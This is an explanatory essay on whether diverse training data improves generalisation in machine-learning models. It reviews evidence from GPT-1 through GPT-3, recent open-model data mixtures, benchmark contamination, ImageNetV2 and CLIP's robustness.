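# Training Data Diversity and Generalisation: Should Models Learn from Everything?

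## The argument and the terms it uses

Training data diversity is how many kinds of text, image or task a machine-learning model learns from, and how much those kinds differ from one another. Generalisation is the model's success on cases that were not in its training data. Many AI researchers hold that diversity produces generalisation. They think training on a narrow slice of data makes a model brittle, while training on nearly everything prepares it for tasks that the data never contained. Their main evidence is the history of language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Early language models learned from a single collection of news or fiction. Later models learned from the open web, and began to attempt translation, summaries and question answering without special training for any of these tasks. Whether diversity was the cause matters to any developer with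 a fixed budget, because every page of cookery or computer code in the training data could be replaced by a page more relevant to the model's intended task.

### How its proponents put it

Dario Amodei, who worked on the language model GPT-2 at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, argued for training on broad data in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models up to and including GPT-1 learned from small datasets covering a narrow range of writing, and that getting better at predicting that writing did little to help them predict other kinds. In his account, models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of web pages. Amodei expects broader training to have the same effect in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and good attempts earn a higher score. He said that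 developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks.

On this account, the purpose of varied training data is to help a model generalise to tasks it has not seen, rather than to cover every task. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although "it's never seen that exact thing before".

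Amodei traces the view to an internal document from 2017, which listed seven things that matter in training a model. Computing power, the quantity of data and the length of training each had their own entry, while breadth shared one with data quality. So Amodei's position is that breadth is necessary along with the other factors, which is a weaker claim than saying that breadth alone makes models generalise.

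Radford, Wu, Amodei and colleagues published a version of this argument in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. They suspected that "single task training on single domain datasets" was a major reason why existing systems generalised poorly. They described a system built for one task as estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Ordinary writing can supply the task, and more varied writing demonstrates more tasks. For example, a web page that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English demonstrates translation. They speculated that a model that predicts enough such pages well will have learned to translate.

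Ilya Sutskever, another author of that paper and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, often appears on the same side. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that when developers asked what data a language model should first learn from, "that answer was everything". His remark was as much about convenience as about results, because developers had a great deal of text and didn't have to choose among it. With RL they do have to choose, because someone has to build each task, and Sutskever suspects that companies take inspiration from the public tests they hope to do well on.

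Sutskever does not think that breadth has solved the problem either. He says in the same interview that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A five-year-old spends most of the day in one house, with very little diversity of data, and can still recognise cars well enough to drive among them. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain this for vision, but doubts that it can explain human ability in mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. The two men agree about what happened to language models but draw different lessons from it, and whether RL will repeat the pattern is in dispute.

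### The vocabulary

Suppose a developer trains a language model only on novels and then gives it a contract to read. The *training distribution* is the range of examples in the training data and how often each kind appears. A novel the model has not seen is an *in-distribution* test because it comes from the same range, while the contract is *out-of-distribution*. Novels, contracts and medical papers are each a *domain*, a kind of data with a common source or subject. The *data mixture* is the share of the training data that comes from each domain. For someone who wants a model to read contracts, novels are *non-domain data*.

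The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is not sharp. A model trained on novels, for example, has seen wills, letters and courtroom scenes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of the field, concedes that measuring the difference between two distributions is often problematic in practice, and the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) adds that the distinction blurs as datasets grow. A contract is plainly in-distribution for a model trained on the whole web, but for most other tests of such a model, outsiders can only guess whether the test material is in-distribution.

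*Pretraining* is the first and usually broadest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand contracts. *Transfer* is the effect of training in one domain or task on performance in another, and it is negative when the training makes that performance worse. A model performs a task *zero-shot* when it has had no training on that task and the prompt contains no worked examples. *In-context learning* is learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights.

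One measurement recurs throughout the subject. *Perplexity* gauges how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where the loss *L* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly each *token*, a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) reports it for Indian legal text, where models adapted to Indian law reach lower perplexities than the originals. Low perplexity is not the same as understanding a contract, but it is cheap to measure on any text whatever, which is why so much of the evidence comes in this form.

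### Three claims in one

The argument bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. The *brittleness claim*: narrow training makes a system fail outside its training distribution. The model raised on novels cannot cope with the contract.
2. The *spillover claim*: non-domain data improves performance even inside the target domain. A contract reader gets better at contracts if it has also learned from novels, code and medical papers.
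3. The *new-task claim*: enough breadth yields competence at tasks absent from the data. A model trained on everything except contracts can handle a contract anyway.

The brittleness claim can be true without mattering to a law firm that will only ever give its model contracts. The firm does need to know whether spillover is real. If the new-task claim is false, broad training is still useful for coverage, meaning that the model does well on many things because its training data included them.

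In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) did roughly the reverse of the running example. They tested how well a model could perform when trained on text with little copyright risk, much of which is law. They trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on successively wider collections, and compared them with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, a broad public corpus.

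| Perplexity on | 86% law | 27% law | 12% law | Pythia (9% law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 15.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Web pages | 37.8 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 81.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 22.9 |

The mostly legal model slightly beat Pythia on law but did more than three times as badly on web pages and reviews, as the brittleness claim predicts. Across the fourteen kinds of text tested, Pythia's lead over the middle model tended to be larger where the wording overlapped less with the middle model's training data (a correlation of −0.72). There is less support for the spillover claim, because predictions of legal text got slightly worse each time the collection was widened.

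However, the mostly legal model trained on only 60 billion tokens, while the other two SILO models trained on 250 and 350 billion, so some of its difficulty with reviews may come from less training. Pythia had the smallest share of legal text but predicted such text better than two of the three SILO models, so the share of legal text cannot fully explain the results.

### What else could explain the results

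Training data usually becomes more diverse alongside other changes. When developers moved from single corpora to the web, they also got more text and text of a different quality, and they built larger models to learn from it. Any of these changes might have produced the generalisation attributed to diversity.

Model size and data quantity are plausible explanations for better generalisation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on one web corpus and also tested them on books, Wikipedia and other text. As the models grew, loss fell smoothly on the web corpus and in parallel on the other text, where it stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. When they trained a large model on subsets of the corpus, their fitted curve implied a cut of about 6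 per cent for each doubling of the data. So out-of-distribution performance can improve considerably without a change in the source of the data. However, the corpus was itself broad, so the experiment does not show whether far more text of a single kind, such as novels, would have worked as well.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) present evidence on the other side in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). Models of different sizes and designs fell close to the same curve, but changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. The two findings are compatible, because a larger model gets further along its curve while the data determines which curve it is on. Size is therefore not the only thing that matters. The result doesn't show that breadth matters,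 though, because the corpora were all broad and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

Data quality can have a large effect on performance even when the range of subjects stays the same. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that training a model on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. If a broad corpus is also cleaner than a narrow one, comparing the two will make breadth look more beneficial than it is.

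The last rival explanation is that the test tasks may have been in the broad data all along, and it is the most awkward one for the new-task claim. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of ten thousand hours of practice, because that practice is somewhere in the text. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data. The mechanism that Radford and colleagues proposed also implies that the tasks are in the data, since it holds that a model learns to translate because the web contains translations. This is a good reason to train on the web, but it is not evidence that a model is competent at tasks absent from its data.

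Exposure of this kind can badly distort comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. At equal computing power, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, both leads shrank to about half a point. The newer models had apparently had more practice at such questions, which made them look like better generalisers in the original scores.

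Filtering out copies of the test questions does not solve the problem, because reworded versions remain. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. The standard filters, all applied together, removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1 per cent of the MBPP ones. Fine-tuning on reworded versions of half a test's questions also raised scores on the other half, but mostly not on related tests. Some of those related tests were poor controls (Olmo 3 scored near chance on one), so the evidence that the gain is limited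 in this way is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. However, a typical MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large body of code will contain, so it is hard to see how a broad corpus could avoid such duplicates.

One way around this is to train on data that cannot contain the task. Levine and colleagues trained a series of models only on text from before 1931 and gave them a Python programming test, with several sample functions in the prompt and a hundred attempts at each problem. The models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small edits of the samples. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters forward, one model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, though the old-text models improved slowly with scale. These results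 give slight support to the in-context form of the new-task claim. Scanning errors held the old-text models back by an unknown amount. A small amount of later text also got past the date filter, enough for the largest model to contain some information about the United Nations.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

The historical record can show that broad training data and broad competence appeared together, but not which of the changes made at the time produced the competence. Failures of narrowly trained systems are evidence only about brittleness. They don't show whether broader data would have prevented the failures or only shifted them to other inputs. Theory can establish the conditions under which learning one task must help with another, but whether real data meets those conditions is a separate question.

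Experiments on small models come closest to a clean test, since researchers can count the tasks and hold the amount of data fixed, but the results may not carry over to large models. The best evidence about spillover comes from pretraining *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one ingredient and keep the rest the same. Comparisons of finished specialist and general models are closer to the choice a buyer faces, but the models usually differ in size, age and budget as well as in data. RL and robotics are useful because their data was narrow until recently, so researchers can widen it deliberately and observe the effect. By trying a broad model in one particular use, a user can find out whether it is worth its price there, but will learn little about why.

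## From single corpora to the web: the record of language models

Before 2018, most researchers trained a language model on a single corpus of news, Wikipedia articles or fiction, as Radford and colleagues wrote in the GPT-2 paper. These corpora varied widely in size. Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia, each supplied only one or two million tokens for training, while the One Billion Word Benchmark supplied about a billion words of news with the sentences shuffled.

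Some early evidence suggested that mixing corpora helps. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) tested language models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One question concerns a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it is too big". They replaced "it" with each noun in turn and chose the version to which a language model gave the higher probability. At first, their best single model got 56.4 per cent right. An ensemble of ten models, trained variously on books, news, Wikipedia passages and Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), got 61.5 per cent. Ensembles trained on several corpora also beat those trained on only one, and Trinh and Le concluded that the diversity of training data mattered.

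Yet they did even better with a narrow corpus matched to the test. They ranked the documents in Common Crawl by how many words and phrases each shared with the test questions (not the answers) and kept the top 0.1 per cent, nearly a million documents, most of them stories. A single model trained on these scored 62.6 per cent, only three questions more than the ten-model ensemble. So for a developer who knew the test in advance, relevant data was at least as useful as varied data.

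### GPT-1 and its novels

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They trained it with 100 passes through BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. They chose books because long stretches of continuous prose let a model learn to use distant context. The One Billion Word Benchmark was about the same size, but its sentences had been shuffled, which destroyed that structure.

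Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 learned from "a bunch of fanfiction, I think", about a billion words in all. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) audited the collection and counted 985 million words. The books were self-published e-books from the site Smashwords, which is close to fan fiction but not the same. Of the 11,038 books that the collection's creators had reported, only 7,185 were distinct titles. Romance made up 26 per cent, a much larger share than in a later collection from the same site, and 600 books were in a category for vampires. There was little non-fiction. The GPT-1 paper nevertheless called this corpus "diverse", which shows how loosely researchers use the word.

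Amodei also said that GPT-1 "didn't generalize well", but the published results are better than his remark suggests. Radford and colleagues pretrained the model on novels, then fine-tuned it separately on 12 datasets and set new records on 9 of them. The datasets included text from science exams, government reports, image captions and Wikipedia articles. Without pretraining, the average score across eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The model had evidently learned something from fiction that it could use on government reports, although fine-tuning had also given it labelled examples of each task.

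GPT-1 also had some zero-shot ability. To classify a film review, for example, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Its scores on four such tests rose steadily during pretraining. Amodei may have been thinking of something else, since he recalled measuring how well models predicted other kinds of text. The GPT-1 paper gives perplexity only for the books (18.4), so outsiders can't check that part of his account.

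### WebText and its accidental lessons

Radford and colleagues explained why they turned to the web, though they didn't directly test their "suspicion" about narrow training. Researchers had already tried training one model on many hand-built tasks, and the two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. If each combination counts as one example of a task, a system might need hundreds or thousands of them to generalise to new tasks. Building that many by hand looked impractical, but ordinary web pages might already contain them.

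Much of Common Crawl, the obvious source, was unintelligible, so the team instead collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 karma (points from other users). After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had a dataset of slightly over 8 million documents (40 GB), which they called WebText. They left out Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it.

Trinh and Le had selected pages that resembled a known test. GPT-2's developers also decided against this, because they wanted "to avoid making assumptions about the tasks" in advance. GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent on the same Winograd questions, seven points above Trinh and Le's best ensemble. This shows that a model can do well on a test without data chosen for it, but not that unselected data is better, because GPT-2 also used a newer kind of network.

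The demonstrations of translation in WebText were accidental. On one page, the writer says, "I'm not the cleverest man in the world", then gives a French saying with its English meaning in brackets. Another page quotes a politician's French post and gives a translation, and a third compares "perfume" with "parfum".

The team had tried to remove non-English pages from WebText, and a language detector later found only 10 MB of French in it, about one part in 4,000. With a few example pairs in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU on translation from French to English and 5 BLEU from English to French. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The French-to-English score beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired translations, but the best such system scored 33.5. The English-to-French score was slightly worse than that of word-by-word substitution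 from a dictionary. A little incidental exposure therefore produced a rudimentary skill, as expected from the mechanism that Radford and colleagues proposed.

Summarising worked in a similar way. Web users often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary, so the researchers put those letters after a news article and let GPT-2 continue the text. Without this cue, its score fell by 6.4 points. Even with it, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

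### What size did, with the data held fixed

The GPT-2 team trained models of four sizes on WebText and tested each on existing benchmarks without fine-tuning. Most of the earlier best results came from models trained on text from the benchmark itself. Results in bold beat the earlier best. Lower is better for every metric except accuracy.

| Test | Earlier best | 117M parameters | 345M | 762M | 1.5B |
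|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 99.8 | **35.1** | **15.6** | **10.9** | **8.6** |
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 59.2 | 46.0 | 55.5 | **60.1** | **63.2** |
| Children's books, common nouns (%) | 85.7 | **87.7** | **92.4** | **93.5** | **93.3** |
| Children's books, names (%) | 82.3 | **83.4** | **87.1** | **88.0** | **89.1** |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.1 | **29.4** | **22.8** | **19.9** | **18.3** |
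| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.5 | 65.9 | 47.3 | **40.3** | **35.8** |
| enwik8, bits per byte | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | **0.97** | **0.93** |
| text8, bits per character | 1.08 | 1.17 | **1.06** | **1.02** | **0.98** |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | **17.5** |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the children's-book test it chooses a missing word from ten options. The two WikiText tests use text from Wikipedia, as do enwik8 and text8.

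The smallest model, which is the size of GPT-1, beat the earlier best in 4 of the 10 rows. The next two did so in 5 and 8, and the largest in 9. All four learned from WebText, so the breadth of the data can't explain why the largest did so much better than the smallest. The effect of size was at least as strong on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest model answered 4.1 per cent correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest. The smallest did no better than giving the most common answer to each type of question.

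Some of these wins are less secure than they look. The benchmarks contain odd formatting, such as detached punctuation, and the team's software for undoing it improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The largest model won on WikiText-103 by only 0.8 points, so it would probably have lost without that software. Its accuracy on LAMBADA was 52.7 per cent, below the earlier best, until the researchers stopped it from answering with very common words. The margins on WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank are too wide for such adjustments to explain, but the earlier models had only one or two million tokens to learn from there and GPT-2 had vastly more, so the quantity of its data could explain those wins as easily as the variety.

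All four GPT-2 models did much worse than specialised models on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Radford and colleagues gave two likely reasons. The benchmark was the largest of the datasets, so the specialised models had plenty of relevant text to learn from. Its sentences are also shuffled, which removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 had learned to use. If the first reason is right, a narrow model can beat a broad one when it has enough data from its own domain. Larger GPT-2 models still did better, with perplexity falling from 75 to 42 although the training data stayed the same.

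### Novels against the web at the same size

Comparing two models of equal size, one trained on novels and the other on the web, would separate the effect of breadth from that of size. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*. Without fine-tuning, they tested several models on pairs or small groups of sentences in which only one sentence made sense, and checked whether it received the highest probability. Random guessing would average 41.6 per cent across the eight tests.

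GPT-1, which was trained on novels, averaged 53.7 per cent, and the GPT-2 model of the same size averaged 52.0. GPT-1 scored higher on six of the eight tests. GPT-2's second-smallest version, with about three times the parameters, averaged 56.4 per cent.

I would not read much into a gap of 1.7 points.

The two models also differed in vocabulary, the length of text they could process at once and how long they trained. Fiction may suit questions about everyday events, as story-like web pages suited Trinh and Le's test. But nothing here suggests that web data alone made a model of this size better at common sense. One plausible reason is that the model was too small. Radford and colleagues reported that all their models still underfitted WebText, meaning they had not learned all they could from it, and this would have affected the smallest model most. If so, broader data helps only when the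 model is large enough to learn from it.

Other evidence from the same period favours breadth more clearly. *RoBERTa* (2019) expanded the training data for a model based on Google's BERT from 16 GB of books and Wikipedia to 160 GB from five corpora, so variety and quantity again rose together. *Probing Across Time* (2021) kept RoBERTa's design fixed and changed its corpus. The most varied corpus produced faster learning and a better model on every kind of knowledge tested, whereas increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 GB to 12 GB brought no such gain. This suggests that more text of one kind has limited value, though the most varied corpus was also the largest.

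### GPT-3 and the weighted mixture

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 and described their method as scaling up "model size, dataset size and diversity, and length of training". They returned to Common Crawl, kept the pages that most resembled high-quality text and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. They then added other sources, partly to increase diversity, and set each source's share by hand. The full dataset held about 500 billion tokens.

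| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (an expanded WebText) | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Common Crawl supplied over 80 per cent of the tokens available for GPT-3 but only 60 per cent of those used in training. GPT-3 was trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered crawl. By this point, training on the whole web already meant giving some parts far more weight than others.

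Results on Natural Questions show how hard it is to tell what caused an improvement. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 4.1 per cent for GPT-2. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and was trained on much more text. Its training data also included Wikipedia, which GPT-2's developers had deliberately left out, and Brown and colleagues noted that these questions tend to concern fine details from Wikipedia. Part of the gain may therefore come from coverage rather than generalisation.

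Brown and colleagues trained models of eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each from the same mixture, which again isolates the effect of size. On LAMBADA, putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10, so in-context learning of this kind evidently needs more than broad data.

The wider corpus also made some benchmarks unusable. The team dropped the four Wikipedia benchmarks because they were entirely in the training data, and the One Billion Word Benchmark because much of it was. Of the language-modelling benchmarks in the table for GPT-2, they kept Penn Treebank, which is older than the modern internet. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on it, against GPT-2's 35.8. The team had meant to remove overlaps with their other tests from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have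 cost too much.

### The mixtures of 2025 and 2026

Later developers kept the broad mixture and made it much bigger. *LLaMA* (2023) used about 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and other sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their current mixtures in this much detail, so the best recent evidence comes from open models.

The documentation for *Olmo 3* (2025) is unusually complete. The model's main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from Common Crawl, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and 6.9 per cent from code. Most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04 per cent. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters based on spam, repetition, language and similar criteria removed 84.6 per cent of them, and removing duplicates cut the remainder by three-quarters. The final mix covers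 a broad range of subjects, but it includes only about 3.15 billion of the original web documents, or one in 80.

Olmo's developers also gave up the GPT-2 team's principle of not choosing data with tests in mind. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best across a suite of tests, and built the corpus accordingly. They kept four benchmarks out of this process, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 beat Marin, an open model of the same size, on all four. But each matches an ability that the developers were already targeting, such as mathematics or code, so the scores are better evidence of generalisation to new questions than to new kinds of task.

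According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's developers favoured diversity for the first 15 trillion tokens of training and quality for the last 5 trillion, and the share of web-crawl data fell from about 49 to 38 per cent. The mixture still includes OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's corpus. The developers also wrote synthetic questions modelled on the format and subject matter of benchmarks, and added legal datasets that include questions about contract clauses. In a trial on a smaller model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens, the legal data raised the average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7, which shows that targeted data could fill a gap left by even a very broad corpus.

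Other developers have made similar choices. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture of 19 datasets, totalling about 12.5 trillion tokens, whose proportions change during training. The mixture includes all of NVIDIA's public pretraining collection, so Motif 3 and NVIDIA's own model are not independent evidence about what broad data does. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a shift from general web text towards code, mathematics and science as training went on. Arcee's data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing probably adds few new subjects, so a corpus can now grow without becoming much broader.

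### How much the record can prove

Between GPT-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI changed almost everything that might matter.

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the largest model | about 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | about 1 billion words | 40 GB | 300 billion tokens |
| Sources | self-published books | pages linked from Reddit | web crawl, Reddit links, books, Wikipedia |
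| Filter for quality | minimum length | at least 3 karma | resemblance to high-quality text |

The order of events fits Amodei's account, since models began to attempt many tasks without fine-tuning once they had both broad data and more parameters. Transfer is still possible after narrow pretraining, as GPT-1 learned from novels and then set records on science exams. Broad data is not sufficient at every model size, because the smallest GPT-2 was trained on the same data as the largest and could do much less.

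There is much better evidence for the effect of model size than for the effect of breadth. OpenAI twice trained a series of models of different sizes on the same data, but it never published the matching experiment for breadth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a single domain. BooksCorpus was probably too small for that, but there was enough news text. RoBERTa's developers collected 76 GB of English news articles in 2019, nearly twice the size of WebText. A model of GPT-2's size trained on those articles would have had more text than GPT-2 and far less variety. If it had translated, summarised and answered questions as well as GPT-2 did, quantity would have explained GPT-2's abilities better than breadth. Later pretraining experiments that vary only the data mixture come closer to showing how much breadth contributes.

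## How systems trained on one narrow source fail elsewhere

Studies of photographs, X-rays, weather and the game of Go test the brittleness claim more directly than the history of language models can. Some tested a trained system on data from a new source. They can reveal a failure, but its cause may be that the new data is harder or labelled by different rules. Others retrained the system with one thing about its training data changed, and these can show that the training data caused the failure.

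### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The version that most researchers use has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs from about the same years and had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original, and the best classifier fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

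Each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Developers had compared models on the old set for almost ten years, and if they had fitted their models to it, later models should have gained less and less on new images. Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Several crowdworkers had checked each image, and its *selection frequency* is the share of them who matched it to its class. When the researchers used only the images with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test set.

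Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a bias in the matching. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by selection frequency, but with only about ten workers per image, some confusing images scored well by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which look rigged until they are flipped again. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85 per cent for the old images and 81 per cent for the new. After correction, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, mention a difference in how many images have several valid labels as another possible cause.

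The ImageNetV2 result is therefore weak evidence about narrow data. Nobody retrained a model on a wider range of images, and one comparison in the original study goes against the claim that narrow data makes models brittle. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images with far less variety. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 3 points on the new test set, while the best ImageNet model lost 11, even though ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images. The comparison is loose, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is an easier test.

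### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

An accurate classifier usually beats a poor one on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore looked for a way to measure robustness separately. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models on the standard test against their accuracy on a shifted, or out-of-distribution, test. The points lay close to a line. *Effective robustness* is how far a model rises above that line:

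$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is model *f*'s accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. For example, the straight line Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts 68.6 per cent for a model that scores 80 per cent on the original test. If the model scores 73 per cent on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 4.4 points.

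Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Many of these techniques were developed for artificial changes such as blur and noise, and most did not help with natural shifts, in which the photographs are unaltered but come from a different source. Only training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

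### Why CLIP was more robust

OpenAI's CLIP did much better. It learned to match pictures with their captions using 400 million images from the web. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana", without any training on ImageNet's labels. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, the models closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven test sets with natural shifts in the images.

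CLIP's developers then fitted a classifier to its features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, and CLIP's advantage in effective robustness almost disappeared. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder effect, with fine-tuned models keeping a significant part of their robustness. In both cases, final training on a single source undid some of the benefit of the earlier, broader training.

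CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find which difference explained its robustness. They ruled out the number of training images because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

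To test whether captions make a model more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these images with the captions and another with class labels. The two kinds of model were about equally robust relative to their ImageNet accuracy, so the captions alone evidently added no robustness. Neither kind came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

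Fang and colleagues next kept the broader images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC, a large collection of Flickr photographs. CLIP-style models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models. They took a model trained on 15 million of these images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 11 per cent whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This model scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the same images with their captions scored 37.9 and 19.9. The two models had similar effective robustness. Different prompts and training objectives made little or no difference, so Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to the "more diverse training distribution".

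Fang and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters and the captions don't. They are weaker evidence that diversity is the property that matters, because the researchers compared existing collections and did not vary diversity itself. ImageNet and YFCC both draw on Flickr, so the number of sources can't explain the difference in results. ImageNet's creators kept only photographs that most annotators matched to one of the 1,000 classes. YFCC had no such filter, so it is probably more varied, but it may also contain more pictures like those in the shifted tests. The models they trained were also much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

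Overlap between training and test images is another possible cause. CLIP's developers searched for near-duplicates and found that they rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points, though they couldn't measure how many the search missed. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) nevertheless concluded that overlap might explain part of CLIP's performance on natural shifts. It also found that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes or deliberate attacks. The 2025 study of language models by Mayilvahanan and colleagues supports Fang and colleagues' central point, since it also pointed to the training data rather than to model size or design.

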